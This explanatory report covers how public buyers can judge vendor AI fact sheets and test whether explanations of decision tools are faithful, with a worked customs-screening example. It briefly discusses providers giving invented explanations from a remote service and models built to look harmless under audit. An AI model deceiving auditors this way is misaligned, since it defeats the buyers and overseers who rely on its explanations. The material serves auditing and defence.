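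Many tools never reached a reviewer. Staff could buy cheap software on a city purchasing card, sign up for a free service, or join a contract that another government had already negotiated. Vendors also added AI features to software the city was already using. A questionnaire attached to formal tenders doesn't cover tools acquired in these ways.

The seven cities are not a representative sample, because the researchers found them through professional contacts and most participants worked for large or medium-sized cities. No vendors took part. Employees of smaller cities tended to feel less prepared, so the situation across all US local governments may well be worse.

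### What 39 completed forms contained

The GovAI Coalition, which the City of San José founded in November 2023, wrote a standard vendor form, the AI FactSheet, so that each agency would not have to invent its own questions. By August 2025 the coalition counted more than 850 public agencies as members. It calls the form the "nutrition facts" of an AI system, and its guide tells agencies to have vendors complete it during procurement. Vendors answer the form's 23 questions in free text, and completed forms go into a searchable registry. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

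Kuehnert and colleagues analyzed the 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information. The team also spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten public officials.

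Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. They stated, for instance, that a tool was meant to help with building permits or to detect urban blight.

Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. In one of them, a vendor of object-detection software wrote that it had collected its datasets "with proprietary methods". Ten forms got the middle score, typically because the vendor named a type of data, such as public government web pages, without explaining how it had obtained the data or whom the data represented. The other seven got the top score. In one of these, the vendor of a writing tool explained that it trained on a random, de-identified sample of text from users with free accounts.

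More than half of the forms reported no performance results (the paper gives the number as 21 in one place and 22 in another). Of the 21, 18 mentioned a metric but gave no figure for it. In a typical answer, a vendor wrote that its chatbot for office staff "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". Another vendor gave a better answer, reporting precision of 79.5 per cent against a target of 90, but didn't describe the test, and the researchers gave it a 2. No answer about performance metrics got a 3. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so nobody outside the company could repeat them.

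High accuracy can mean very little when a tool is looking for something rare. In the customs example, only 100 of 100,000 shipments hold contraband, so a tool that never raised an alert would be 99.9 per cent accurate. When asked about performance, one vendor cited a 70 to 90 per cent reduction in the time staff spend writing reports. That figure is useful to a finance department, but it does not show whether the tool puts errors into the reports.

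Even when a form includes real figures, buyers need to know how to interpret them. In the City of San José's *AI Reviews & Inventory*, the entry for a Google translation tool gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The tool scored 34 from Vietnamese into English and 74 in the other direction. City staff approved it and noted that the weaker direction needed work. But according to the same entry, Google strongly discourages comparing BLEU scores across languages. In the field for the conditions in which the tool works best, the entry has "No specific documentation provided", followed by an inference from the training data.

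The study has limits. The researchers used their own judgment to match the form's questions to parts of the rubric, and other people might have matched them differently. The scores measure how informative the answers are, and the team did not test the products to check whether the answers were true. All the vendors chose to fill in the form, so the sample leaves out the companies that refuse to answer, which Johnson and colleagues heard so much about.

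The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks vendors how the system explains its predictions, and whether experts, users and affected people can understand the outcomes. The researchers did not score those answers separately, which is the biggest gap for a buyer who cares about explanations. The FactSheet also doesn't ask whether anyone has checked that the explanations are faithful to the decision logic. Most vendors reported no figures even for ordinary performance, so they probably wouldn't volunteer figures for faithfulness.

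An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a sample completed for a fictitious company that sells audio software. Its answer on explanation is that the model "largely remains a black box". This is more useful to a buyer than a vague assurance, because it makes clear that any explanation would have to come from a post-hoc method. The sample also states plainly that the model changes about once a year and that a customer who declines the new version can't keep using the system. A buyer with those terms would have to repeat its tests every year.

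### Why vendors say so little

Many of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed saw the form as advertising. The registry is public, and a small company may hope its form will be the first thing a new customer reads. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials read the forms the same way. A finance specialist in a small city said she did not want to know how the AI worked, only how it would solve the problem.

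Vendors also feared that competitors would see what they disclosed. US public-records laws let anyone request documents from an agency, so vendors assumed that whatever they wrote to a government might become public. They were most reluctant to describe their methods, such as the instructions they write for a language model, which one vendor called "our edge". Small firms without legal staff felt this risk most.

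Other vendors didn't have the information, and BSA objected to GSA's draft clause for the same reason. Many vendors build their products on a model from a larger company such as OpenAI and can't find out what data it was trained on.

These reasons explain missing training data better than missing test results. A vendor can run its finished product on a thousand cases and report how often it was wrong without revealing its instructions or the model's weights, and without help from the company that made the model. The more likely obstacle is that the result might look bad. Some of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed thought companies were unwilling to report unfavourable results. When one city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, the vendor provided no evaluations or advice on how to conduct one, so staff had to devise their own measures.

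### One answer about explanations

Suppose the customs service asks how its tool explains alerts, and the vendor replies, "Every alert comes with its top three reasons." For the shipment that scored 81, the screen would show the route, the shipper's postcode and the months since the first shipment.

The reply only promises that three reasons will appear, and they could be plausible without being faithful. It leaves out four things:

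- **The method.** The reasons might come from SHAP, from LIME, from a list of rules, or from a language model that writes a note once the score is known. These can name different fields for the same shipment.
- **The data on which the vendor checked the reasons.** It may have used traffic from a port with quite different goods, or it may never have checked.
- **The error rate.** The service doesn't know how often the list includes a field that hardly affected the score, or omits one that did.
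- **The model version.** If the vendor has retrained the model since the check, the result may no longer hold.

A fuller reply might read: "Version 4.2 uses SHAP. We checked 5,000 alerts from two ports in 2025, and in 8 per cent of them a field outside the list affected the score more than the first reason did." These figures are invented, but the customs service could verify a reply like this by running the same check on its own shipments and seeing whether it also gets about 8 per cent.

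Answers about settings can be incomplete in the same way. The FactSheet asks vendors to describe all configuration options and default settings, and whether customers can stay on the current version of the model. A vendor could answer part of this with "Customers can configure the alert threshold," but the buyer would still not know what range of thresholds the vendor had tested, or how many more false alarms to expect at a threshold of 55 than at 70.

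### What a buyer can take from the documents

Documents are good evidence of intended use. If a vendor writes that its tool is for sea cargo, a customs service that uses it on air passengers knows it is going beyond that use. Documents also show which features the vendor claims to offer.

They can also record commitments, provided these end up in the contract. The GovAI Coalition publishes a ready-made addendum, and several of the cities Johnson and colleagues interviewed had borrowed from it. Among other things, it requires vendors to give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Such terms are rare. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) covers thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77 per cent of their provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3 per cent concern transparency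 and 2.4 per cent concern fairness and accountability.

No document can establish that a tool's explanations are faithful, because someone has to compare them with the model's behaviour over many cases. An honest vendor may never have done this.

Kuehnert and colleagues still see value in the form, which they think works best as the start of a conversation. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship", and the two sides could then work on the problem together. Agencies can also follow up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they look at. In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, a co-author of the paper, advises agencies to judge a form by whether it is informative enough to start such a discussion. To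 assess quality, Kuehnert and colleagues recommend independent audits, pilots and system testing, and they advise the coalition not to base any quality certificate on the forms alone.

This is sensible advice, but the evidence that conversation leads to better disclosure is weak. It comes from interviews with people already active in the coalition, and nobody measured what agencies learned later. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied also struggled to get vendors already under contract to cooperate. Some vendors refused to hand over data or to let the city switch off new AI features. A buyer should therefore have most of the conversation before signing.

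The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. That would make it harder for vendors to refuse, though it might not improve their answers. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI, and the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these are difficult to find or uninformative. Agencies have different incentives from vendors, but their statements suggest that an organisation can comply with a duty to disclose and still disclose very little. A buyer who makes fact sheets compulsory would also have to decide in advance which answers are too vague to accept, and be willing to reject a bid over them.

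## Why an explanation can differ from the decision logic

A vendor can answer every question honestly and still supply explanations that misdescribe its tool. Some causes are mathematical and affect any post-hoc method. Another arises when the vendor runs the model on its own server and the reader cannot check the explanation.

### A simpler copy of the model

Many post-hoc methods explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one that imitates it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time differs from it in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which.

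Because alerts are rare, a high agreement figure can be as uninformative as a high accuracy figure, so a buyer should ask for agreement on the alerts alone. Even if the two models agree fully, they can reach the same outputs by using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

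A local approximation has a smaller aim, which is to imitate the model only near one case. LIME fits a formula of this kind:

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z is an altered copy of the flagged shipment with n input fields. The method shows the reader the weights w, which it chooses along with b to minimize the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all the copies, where f is the real model and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the shipment.

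Suppose that, with every other field fixed, a shipment's score depends on its declared value v, in thousands of euros from 0 to 10, as f(v) = 70 + (v − 5)², and that a score of 70 or more raises an alert. A shipment declared at 2 scores 79 and raises an alert. Near that value, the score falls by about 6 for each extra thousand euros, so the local approximation is g(v) = 91 − 6v. An officer using this approximation would infer that a declared value of 4 gives a score of 67 and no alert. The actual score is 71 at 4 and 79 at 8. The score never drops below 70, so the shipment raises an alert at every declared value.

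The result also depends on the region the altered copies cover. If the method draws them evenly from 0 to 10 and weights them equally, the best straight line is flat, and the explanation will be that declared value does not matter. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, therefore treat the region as part of the explanation and measure error as the share of cases within it on which the simple model and the real one disagree. If a vendor reports weights without the region, its explanation is incomplete.

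### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

SHAP shares out the score with a formula from game theory, the Shapley value. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others take baseline values. The result is the average change in the score when input i switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs.

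Suppose a model scores shipments on two inputs, the shipper and the route. An established shipper scores 10 on the direct route and 30 through a third port. A new shipper scores 20 on the direct route and 80 through a third port, and this last case is the flagged shipment. The baseline is the established shipper on the direct route. Switching to the third port adds 20 points if the route is changed first (10 to 30) and 60 if it is changed second (20 to 80), so the route's share is the average, 40. Switching to the new shipper adds 10 points if the shipper is changed first (10 to 20) and 50 if it is changed second (30 to 80), so the shipper's share is 30. Together, the two shares account for the 70 points above the baseline.

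Other baselines give other answers for the same shipment and the same model:

| Baseline | Share of the route | Share of the new shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, established shipper | 40 | 30 |
| Direct route, new shipper | 60 | 0 |
| Third port, established shipper | 0 | 50 |
| Traffic of established shippers, 90% through the third port | 4 | 48 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but each row compares the shipment with a different baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, so someone has to choose one. If the vendor takes its baseline from a port where nearly all shipments arrive through a third port, officers elsewhere will see alerts that hardly mention the route.

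An explanation also depends on which of the model's outputs it explains. If the method explains the alert instead of the score, the two inputs above each get half the credit, since neither alone would have reached 70. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found that switching between explaining a model's probability, its log-odds and its yes-or-no decision can change both the sign of an input's share of the credit and which input ranks first.

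Some versions of the method credit inputs that the model never uses, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. This can happen when the method fills in missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) has an example in which an input with a weight of zero gets as much credit as an input the model uses, because the two are correlated. A buyer who doesn't know which version produced an explanation therefore can't treat a share for the shipper's postcode as proof that the tool uses the postcode.

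### When methods disagree

With so many choices open, different methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84 per cent had met it in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

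*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a credit-risk case in which the explanation methods SHAP and LIME were compared across 100 test cases. They agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but only weakly on their order. LIME ranked home ownership first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. A screen that shows the top three reasons would therefore have included home ownership with LIME but not with SHAP.

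Disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that methods with different baselines compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. But an officer who reads "reasons for this alert" doesn't know which quantity she is looking at.

The sizes of the SHAP shares may be less stable than their order. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the prediction model fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people, yet in some conditions up to 94 per cent had a large change in their SHAP shares while their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the shares barely changed. A buyer can therefore rely a little more on "route came first" than on "route contributed 31 points", provided the vendor always uses the same method and baseline.

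### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

An officer or shipper usually wants to know what would happen if a field were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients (a method for neural networks), can fail to answer this any better than a guess. These methods are complete, meaning that the shares they assign to the inputs add up to the score minus the average baseline score. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

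Suppose someone uses the shares to decide between two claims about the model near one case, such as "a higher declared value raises the score" and "a higher declared value lowers it". Call the first the default claim. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of keeping the default when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the other claim is true. The theorem states that

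specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip meets this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. Always rejecting the default also meets it, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

When a model has a single input, completeness requires that input's share to equal the score at its actual value minus the score at the baseline. In the declared-value example, f(2) is 79 and f(5) is 70, so with a baseline of 5 the share is 9. A second model could also score 79 at 2 and 70 at 5, but rise just after 2 before it falls. Its share would also be 9, although a slightly higher declared value would raise its score and lower the first model's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any share and any local behaviour.

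The proof assumes that the baseline includes values away from the case in question, as it normally does, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain the counterexamples, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The result does not apply to linear models. Strictly, it does not apply to tree models like the customs tool's either, because their output changes in steps and the proof uses sloping lines, but the one-input argument works just as well with steps.

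These guarantees cover the worst case, and a model trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction to change an input and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

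One remedy is to change the model's inputs and see how the score changes. In one example with ten inputs, roughly 20,000 queries were enough to detect over 90 per cent of real sensitivities with no false findings. This guarantee assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, which a tree model doesn't have. A buyer can still test tree models this way, but with less certainty about what happens between the tested values.

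### Explanations from a remote service

An explanation can also differ from the decision logic because the provider is dishonest. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a provider to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. In their setting, the model runs on the provider's server, and a user sends it one case and receives one decision with one explanation. They prove that the user cannot rule out an invented explanation, even if she can check that it fits her details and the decision. Many different models would have produced the same decision in her case, and an explanation of any of them would look equally good to her.

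Comparing decisions can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer says he turned a guest away because of his shoes, but admits another guest in the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan look for two cases that match on every input the provider admits to using, differ on an input it denies using, and get different decisions. One such pair proves that the denied input matters. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the input doesn't matter, because such a pair may exist among the cases nobody tested.

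To see how many tries this might take, the researchers trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and swapped four sensitive inputs between real customers. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25 per cent of cases on average, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27 per cent. They estimated that 99 per cent confidence would require 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. A rejected customer can't send that many applications, but a buyer with a test account can if the contract stops the provider from blocking the queries.

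Pooling the explanations that people happen to receive is a poor way to audit a decision tool. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that an auditor who sees only a random collection of outputs and local explanations needs several cases inside the region each explanation covers. If a region covers one shipment in a million, a month of 100,000 shipments will usually contain no other case from that region to compare. Their result doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no clear region. Researchers have also built models that look harmless under audit, so a buyer shouldn't assume a model is sound because its explanations reveal no problems.

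### The case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that buyers in high-stakes settings should stop asking for explanations of opaque models and use interpretable ones, whose explanation is the calculation itself. Her argument has five premises:

1. When the data consist of meaningful fields, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models let the team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions considerably.
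2. Post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful.
3. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map, which highlights where in an image a model is looking, was almost identical for "this is a husky" and "this is a flute".
4. Staff have to combine a score with facts the tool lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know that.
5. Complicated tools invite mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, over half of all forms contain an error.

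The fourth and fifth premises are weaker than they seem. A judge could learn what COMPAS ignores from a plain list of its inputs, although not how far to adjust for it. Typing errors increase with the number of fields, so an opaque model with six fields would have fewer of them than a readable one with 130. The argument depends mostly on the first two premises. If explanations can mislead and an interpretable model is just as accurate, a buyer gains little from the opaque one. If the opaque model is much more accurate, the buyer has to weigh the interpretable model's clearer reasons against more missed contraband or more needless searches.

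Rudin's best example in support of the first premise is a three-rule model, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

### How large the accuracy gap is

For tables of data, how much accuracy a buyer loses by choosing an interpretable model depends on the model. Plain linear models are now clearly less accurate than the best methods. *TabAbax* (2026) compares 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 32 per cent lower than a tuned linear model's, but only 10 per cent lower than the top-rated method's.

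Explainable boosting machines do better. They add up one curve per input, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of inputs, and a reader can plot every part. In a cardiovascular screening task, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.843 for such a model and 0.844 for the best alternative, a difference within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the alternative took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

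Other results favour the opaque model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random true target above a random harmless case. The opaque model reached 0.917, and an interpretable model built from curves reached 0.900. The study also turned explanations of the opaque model into predictors, which lost little accuracy. The paper presents this as evidence against Rudin. But she objected that an explanation can imitate a model well and still use the wrong inputs, and predictive accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

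A buyer who is dissatisfied with one interpretable model should try another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, which is what most decision tools do. The study did not include opaque models, so it does not show how interpretable models compare with them.

Image models are harder to make interpretable, which matters for weapons scanners and medical scans. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. One design compares parts of a new image with learned example parts. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) reports that this design was slightly more accurate than the opaque version of two networks but 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the opaque version of a third. That opaque version was the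 most accurate model tested, so a buyer who wanted the highest accuracy would still have chosen it.

Another design, the concept bottleneck model, first detects named concepts, such as a red head or a white chest in a photo of a bird, and then combines them into a decision. Calling this design "interpretable" can be misleading. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that concept scores can carry hidden information beyond the named concepts, which raises accuracy but makes the explanation unfaithful. Forcing each concept to a yes or no reduces this leak but lowers accuracy considerably. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a training method that curbs the leak and still outperforms the opaque model, so the gap may be closing. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes concept models for text, but it is too early to promise buyers that these match large language models.

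Even a single decision tree can be too large to interpret if it has 5,000 branches. Rudin accepts that interpretability depends on the field in which a model is used, and cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. A buyer can therefore limit the model's size in the specification, or ask an officer to work out a few scores by hand.

Rudin sees no remedy except policy for the commercial objection. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could copy three rules onto a card. Buyers can respond by paying for development, testing and upkeep instead of secrecy. An interpretable model also doesn't have to be public. The customs service could read its points card in full and still keep it from smugglers.

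### What each level of access lets a buyer establish

A buyer that sees only the tool's outputs on live cases can count alerts and, after inspections, work out how many were correct. It can also notice contradictory explanations if two similar cases happen to turn up. But it can't find out what the tool would have done with a different route, so it has no good way to tell a faithful explanation from an invented one.

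Unlimited queries change this because they let the buyer choose the cases. The buyer can change only the postcode and see whether the score changes, which gives direct evidence about the decision logic. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes such access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries can prove that a field matters but not that it never does, and the number of combinations to try grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Six customs fields are manageable, but an X-ray image has far too many pixels.

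If a tool's logs record the inputs, the model version and the threshold, the buyer can establish what the tool received on a given day and which settings it used. A buyer with query access to the same version can also rerun the case. Logs alone don't show why an input led to a particular score, and a language model's written steps need separate tests.

A buyer that has a copy of the model can run as many queries as it likes without the vendor seeing them. If it is a tree model, the buyer can also search every branch. If the postcode appears in none of them, it cannot directly affect any score, which no number of queries could have established. Inspecting a large neural network reveals much less, because its weights don't translate into reasons. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more than queries.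 But *Pando* (2026) proves that inspecting the internals adds nothing if queries and the model's own account already reveal the decision rule. The buyer also needs the version numbers in the logs to confirm that the copy it examined is the version the vendor runs.

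## Testing whether an explanation matches a scoring model

Most explanations imply something about how the score would respond to a change in the inputs, so a buyer who can query the tool freely can test them. For instance, if the route is the main reason for an alert, the score should fall when the route changes.

The table lists six tests with example pass marks. In the table, "queries" means unlimited queries to the model version and settings that the buyer will use.

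| Test | Input | Measure | Example pass mark | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralise the named reason | Flagged cases and their explanations | Fall in the score | Larger than for any other input in 90% of cases | Queries |
| Neutralise the unnamed inputs | The same cases | Fall in the score | No unnamed input lowers the mean score by more than 0.05 | Queries |
| Check the counterfactual | Cases with a stated counterfactual | Share of cases in which the output changes as stated | 99% | Queries |
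| Repeat near-identical cases | Pairs of cases with a trivial difference and nearly equal scores | Share of pairs with the same first reason | 95% | Queries that return explanations |
| Randomise the model | The same cases in the real model and a scrambled one | Rank correlation between the two sets of explanations | Below 0.2 | Weights and training data, or a vendor who runs the test |
| Plant a known rule | A test model that contains the rule | Share of cases in which the method names the rule's inputs and no others | 95% | The explanation software |

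### Neutralising named and unnamed reasons

Neutralising a field means replacing its value with an uninformative one and leaving the rest of the case unchanged. To neutralise the route, the customs service could rescore the flagged shipment using the routes of randomly chosen shipments that raised no alert, then average the scores. It would then do the same with every field the explanation did not name.

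Suppose the service tests 200 flagged shipments for which the tool gives the route as the main reason. It divides the scores by 100, so they run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.70. Neutralising the route lowers the mean score by 0.04. Neutralising the shipper's postcode, which appears in none of the explanations, lowers it by 0.21. Neutralising the other four fields one at a time lowers it by 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01.

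The six falls average 0.055, so a field picked at random would on average have been a slightly better answer than the route. The service can conclude that "mainly the route" is a misleading description of these 200 scores as a group. It can also conclude that the model responds to the postcode, because only the postcode changed between the two runs. An officer who trusts the screen will check the route papers but not the postcode.

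The route may still be the right explanation for some shipments, because a mean fall of 0.04 could come from 20 shipments whose scores fell by 0.40 and 180 whose scores didn't move. The service should therefore look at the individual falls as well as the mean. It should also count the alerts that disappear, because a shipment that scored 0.95 still raises an alert after losing 0.21.

Either a suspicious route or a suspicious postcode may also be enough for a high score, in which case neutralising one changes little while the other remains. The service can test this by neutralising both at once. If the mean score falls by 0.25, the combined effect is just the sum of the separate effects, and the route matters little. If it falls by 0.45, neutralising the route lowers the score by 0.24 once the postcode has been neutralised, so the explanation was incomplete but not invented.

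Correlated fields cause a further problem. Shippers in a port district may nearly all use the same route. When the service gives one of them a postcode 600 kilometres inland and keeps the route, it may create a shipment that nobody has sent. The training data for the vendor's trees contained no such case, so part of the 0.21 could be due to the odd combination.

The service can repeat the test using only postcodes that occurred with the same route in last year's traffic. If the fall is still about 0.19, odd combinations are not the main cause. If it shrinks to 0.05, the first figure may have been an artefact, or the realistic replacements may all be neighbouring districts that the model treats alike. Pairs of real shipments that differ only in the postcode would help to show which, if the service can find enough of them.

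The test also does not show that the postcode is an unfair or useless input, because shippers in some districts may smuggle more. Deciding that requires checking error rates and the law.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) turns the idea into a pass-or-fail rule for each case: changing the top-ranked input should move the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one by the same amount. This works for numbers, but a route and a postcode have no common unit, so the service would have to replace both with values from the same random shipments. A second rule is that changing an input with almost no credit should make no meaningful difference to the output. An explanation that breaks this rule gives inputs the wrong shares of credit, even if it ranks them correctly.

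The same paper describes a test that is useful after a model is retrained. If two models with similar accuracy have different top reasons, each should be more sensitive to its own top reason than to the other's. For example, if the top reason for the same shipments is the route in version 4.1 and the postcode in version 4.2, then version 4.1 should be more sensitive to the route, and version 4.2 to the postcode. The service can use this test to check whether the model changed or only the explanations did.

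### How much damage unrealistic inputs do

The clearest measurement comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which tested image models. A standard network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photos correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photo with a uniform colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photos with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still in the photos, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on photos like these.

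Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain. The tester deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from both the training and test photos, trains a new network, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the method is good, accuracy should fall steeply.

One study tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three photo collections, training five networks on each version of the data with pixels deleted. Three common methods, including Integrated Gradients, identified important pixels no better than random selection. Only two techniques, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, clearly beat chance. An artificial example with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, showed why retraining mattered. Without retraining, even a ranking that put the useless inputs first looked good.

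One fault of retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the buyer is paying for. Another is that if two inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. The customs service could delete the route, retrain, and see no loss of accuracy because the postcodes reveal the routes, even though the original tool might have relied heavily on the route. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in this test and in a related one called ROAD. Hooker and colleagues' results are still a reason to compare every explanation with a random one, which buyers can do without repeating the whole procedure.

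### Checking counterfactuals and near-identical cases

A counterfactual explanation is the easiest to test because it is a prediction. For the shipment that scored 81, the explanation was that the direct route would have given 58 and no alert. The service changes the route, resubmits the shipment at the same threshold and reads the new score. If it does this for 200 shipments and 17 still raise an alert, those 17 explanations were false. The other 183 are true of the changes they describe, but they don't establish that the route was the main reason, since a different postcode might have lowered the scores further.

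The same check works for other explanations if someone first turns them into predictions. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), an evaluator derives five edits from each explanation, works out the outcome the explanation implies for each edit, and compares those outcomes with the model's. The models predict diabetes, rearrest and credit risk. A random explanation should get about half the outcomes right, so a score of 60 per cent would be barely better than guessing.

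In customs, the guessing rate could be much higher than half. If most small edits leave an alert in place, an explanation that always implies "still an alert" will usually be right. The service can avoid this by including equal numbers of edits that should and should not cancel the alert.

The benchmark also includes models rebuilt without their most important input, which for diabetes was glucose. An explanation that still attributed the result to glucose would be wrong, even if it seemed sensible to a doctor.

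To test stability, the service makes a trivial change, such as raising a declared weight from 4,200 to 4,210 kilograms, and compares the explanations. It should keep only the pairs whose scores barely differ, because a large change in the score should change the explanation too. The service can also submit the same shipment twice, because LIME builds its explanation from randomly altered copies of the shipment and may give different reasons each time.

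Some explanation methods can be unstable even when the model is stable. Suppose a model's output is 0 for input values up to 100 and rises by 1 for each unit above that. Moving from 99.9 to 100.1 changes the output by only 0.1, but a method that reports the slope will give the input an importance of 0 at 99.9 and 1 at 100.1. An officer would see the input listed as a reason for one shipment but not for another that is practically the same.

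Stability is a weak sign of faithfulness, however. A screen that gave "route" as the reason for every shipment would be perfectly stable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with image models. On one network, the most stable method was attention rollout, which traces how a network passes information between parts of an image, but its maps were nearly flat and highlighted no particular part of the image.

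### Randomising the model

An explanation that depends on what a model has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps (heat maps) in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights in trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output end. After each step, they compared the new heat map with the original.

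Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps for a scrambled network as for a working one. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, no longer matched the original. Someone looking only at the pictures could have missed this difference, so the buyer needs a numerical comparison.

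In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network learned nothing that applies to new images. If its explanations resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the explanations can't reflect what the latter learned about the link between images and labels.

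The second check also works for tree models, which have no layers to scramble. The customs vendor could train another copy of its tool on the same shipments with the inspection results shuffled. If both copies show the same three reasons for most shipments, the reasons have little to do with contraband. The vendor will normally have to run this test because even an auditor with the weights and source code typically doesn't get the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes.

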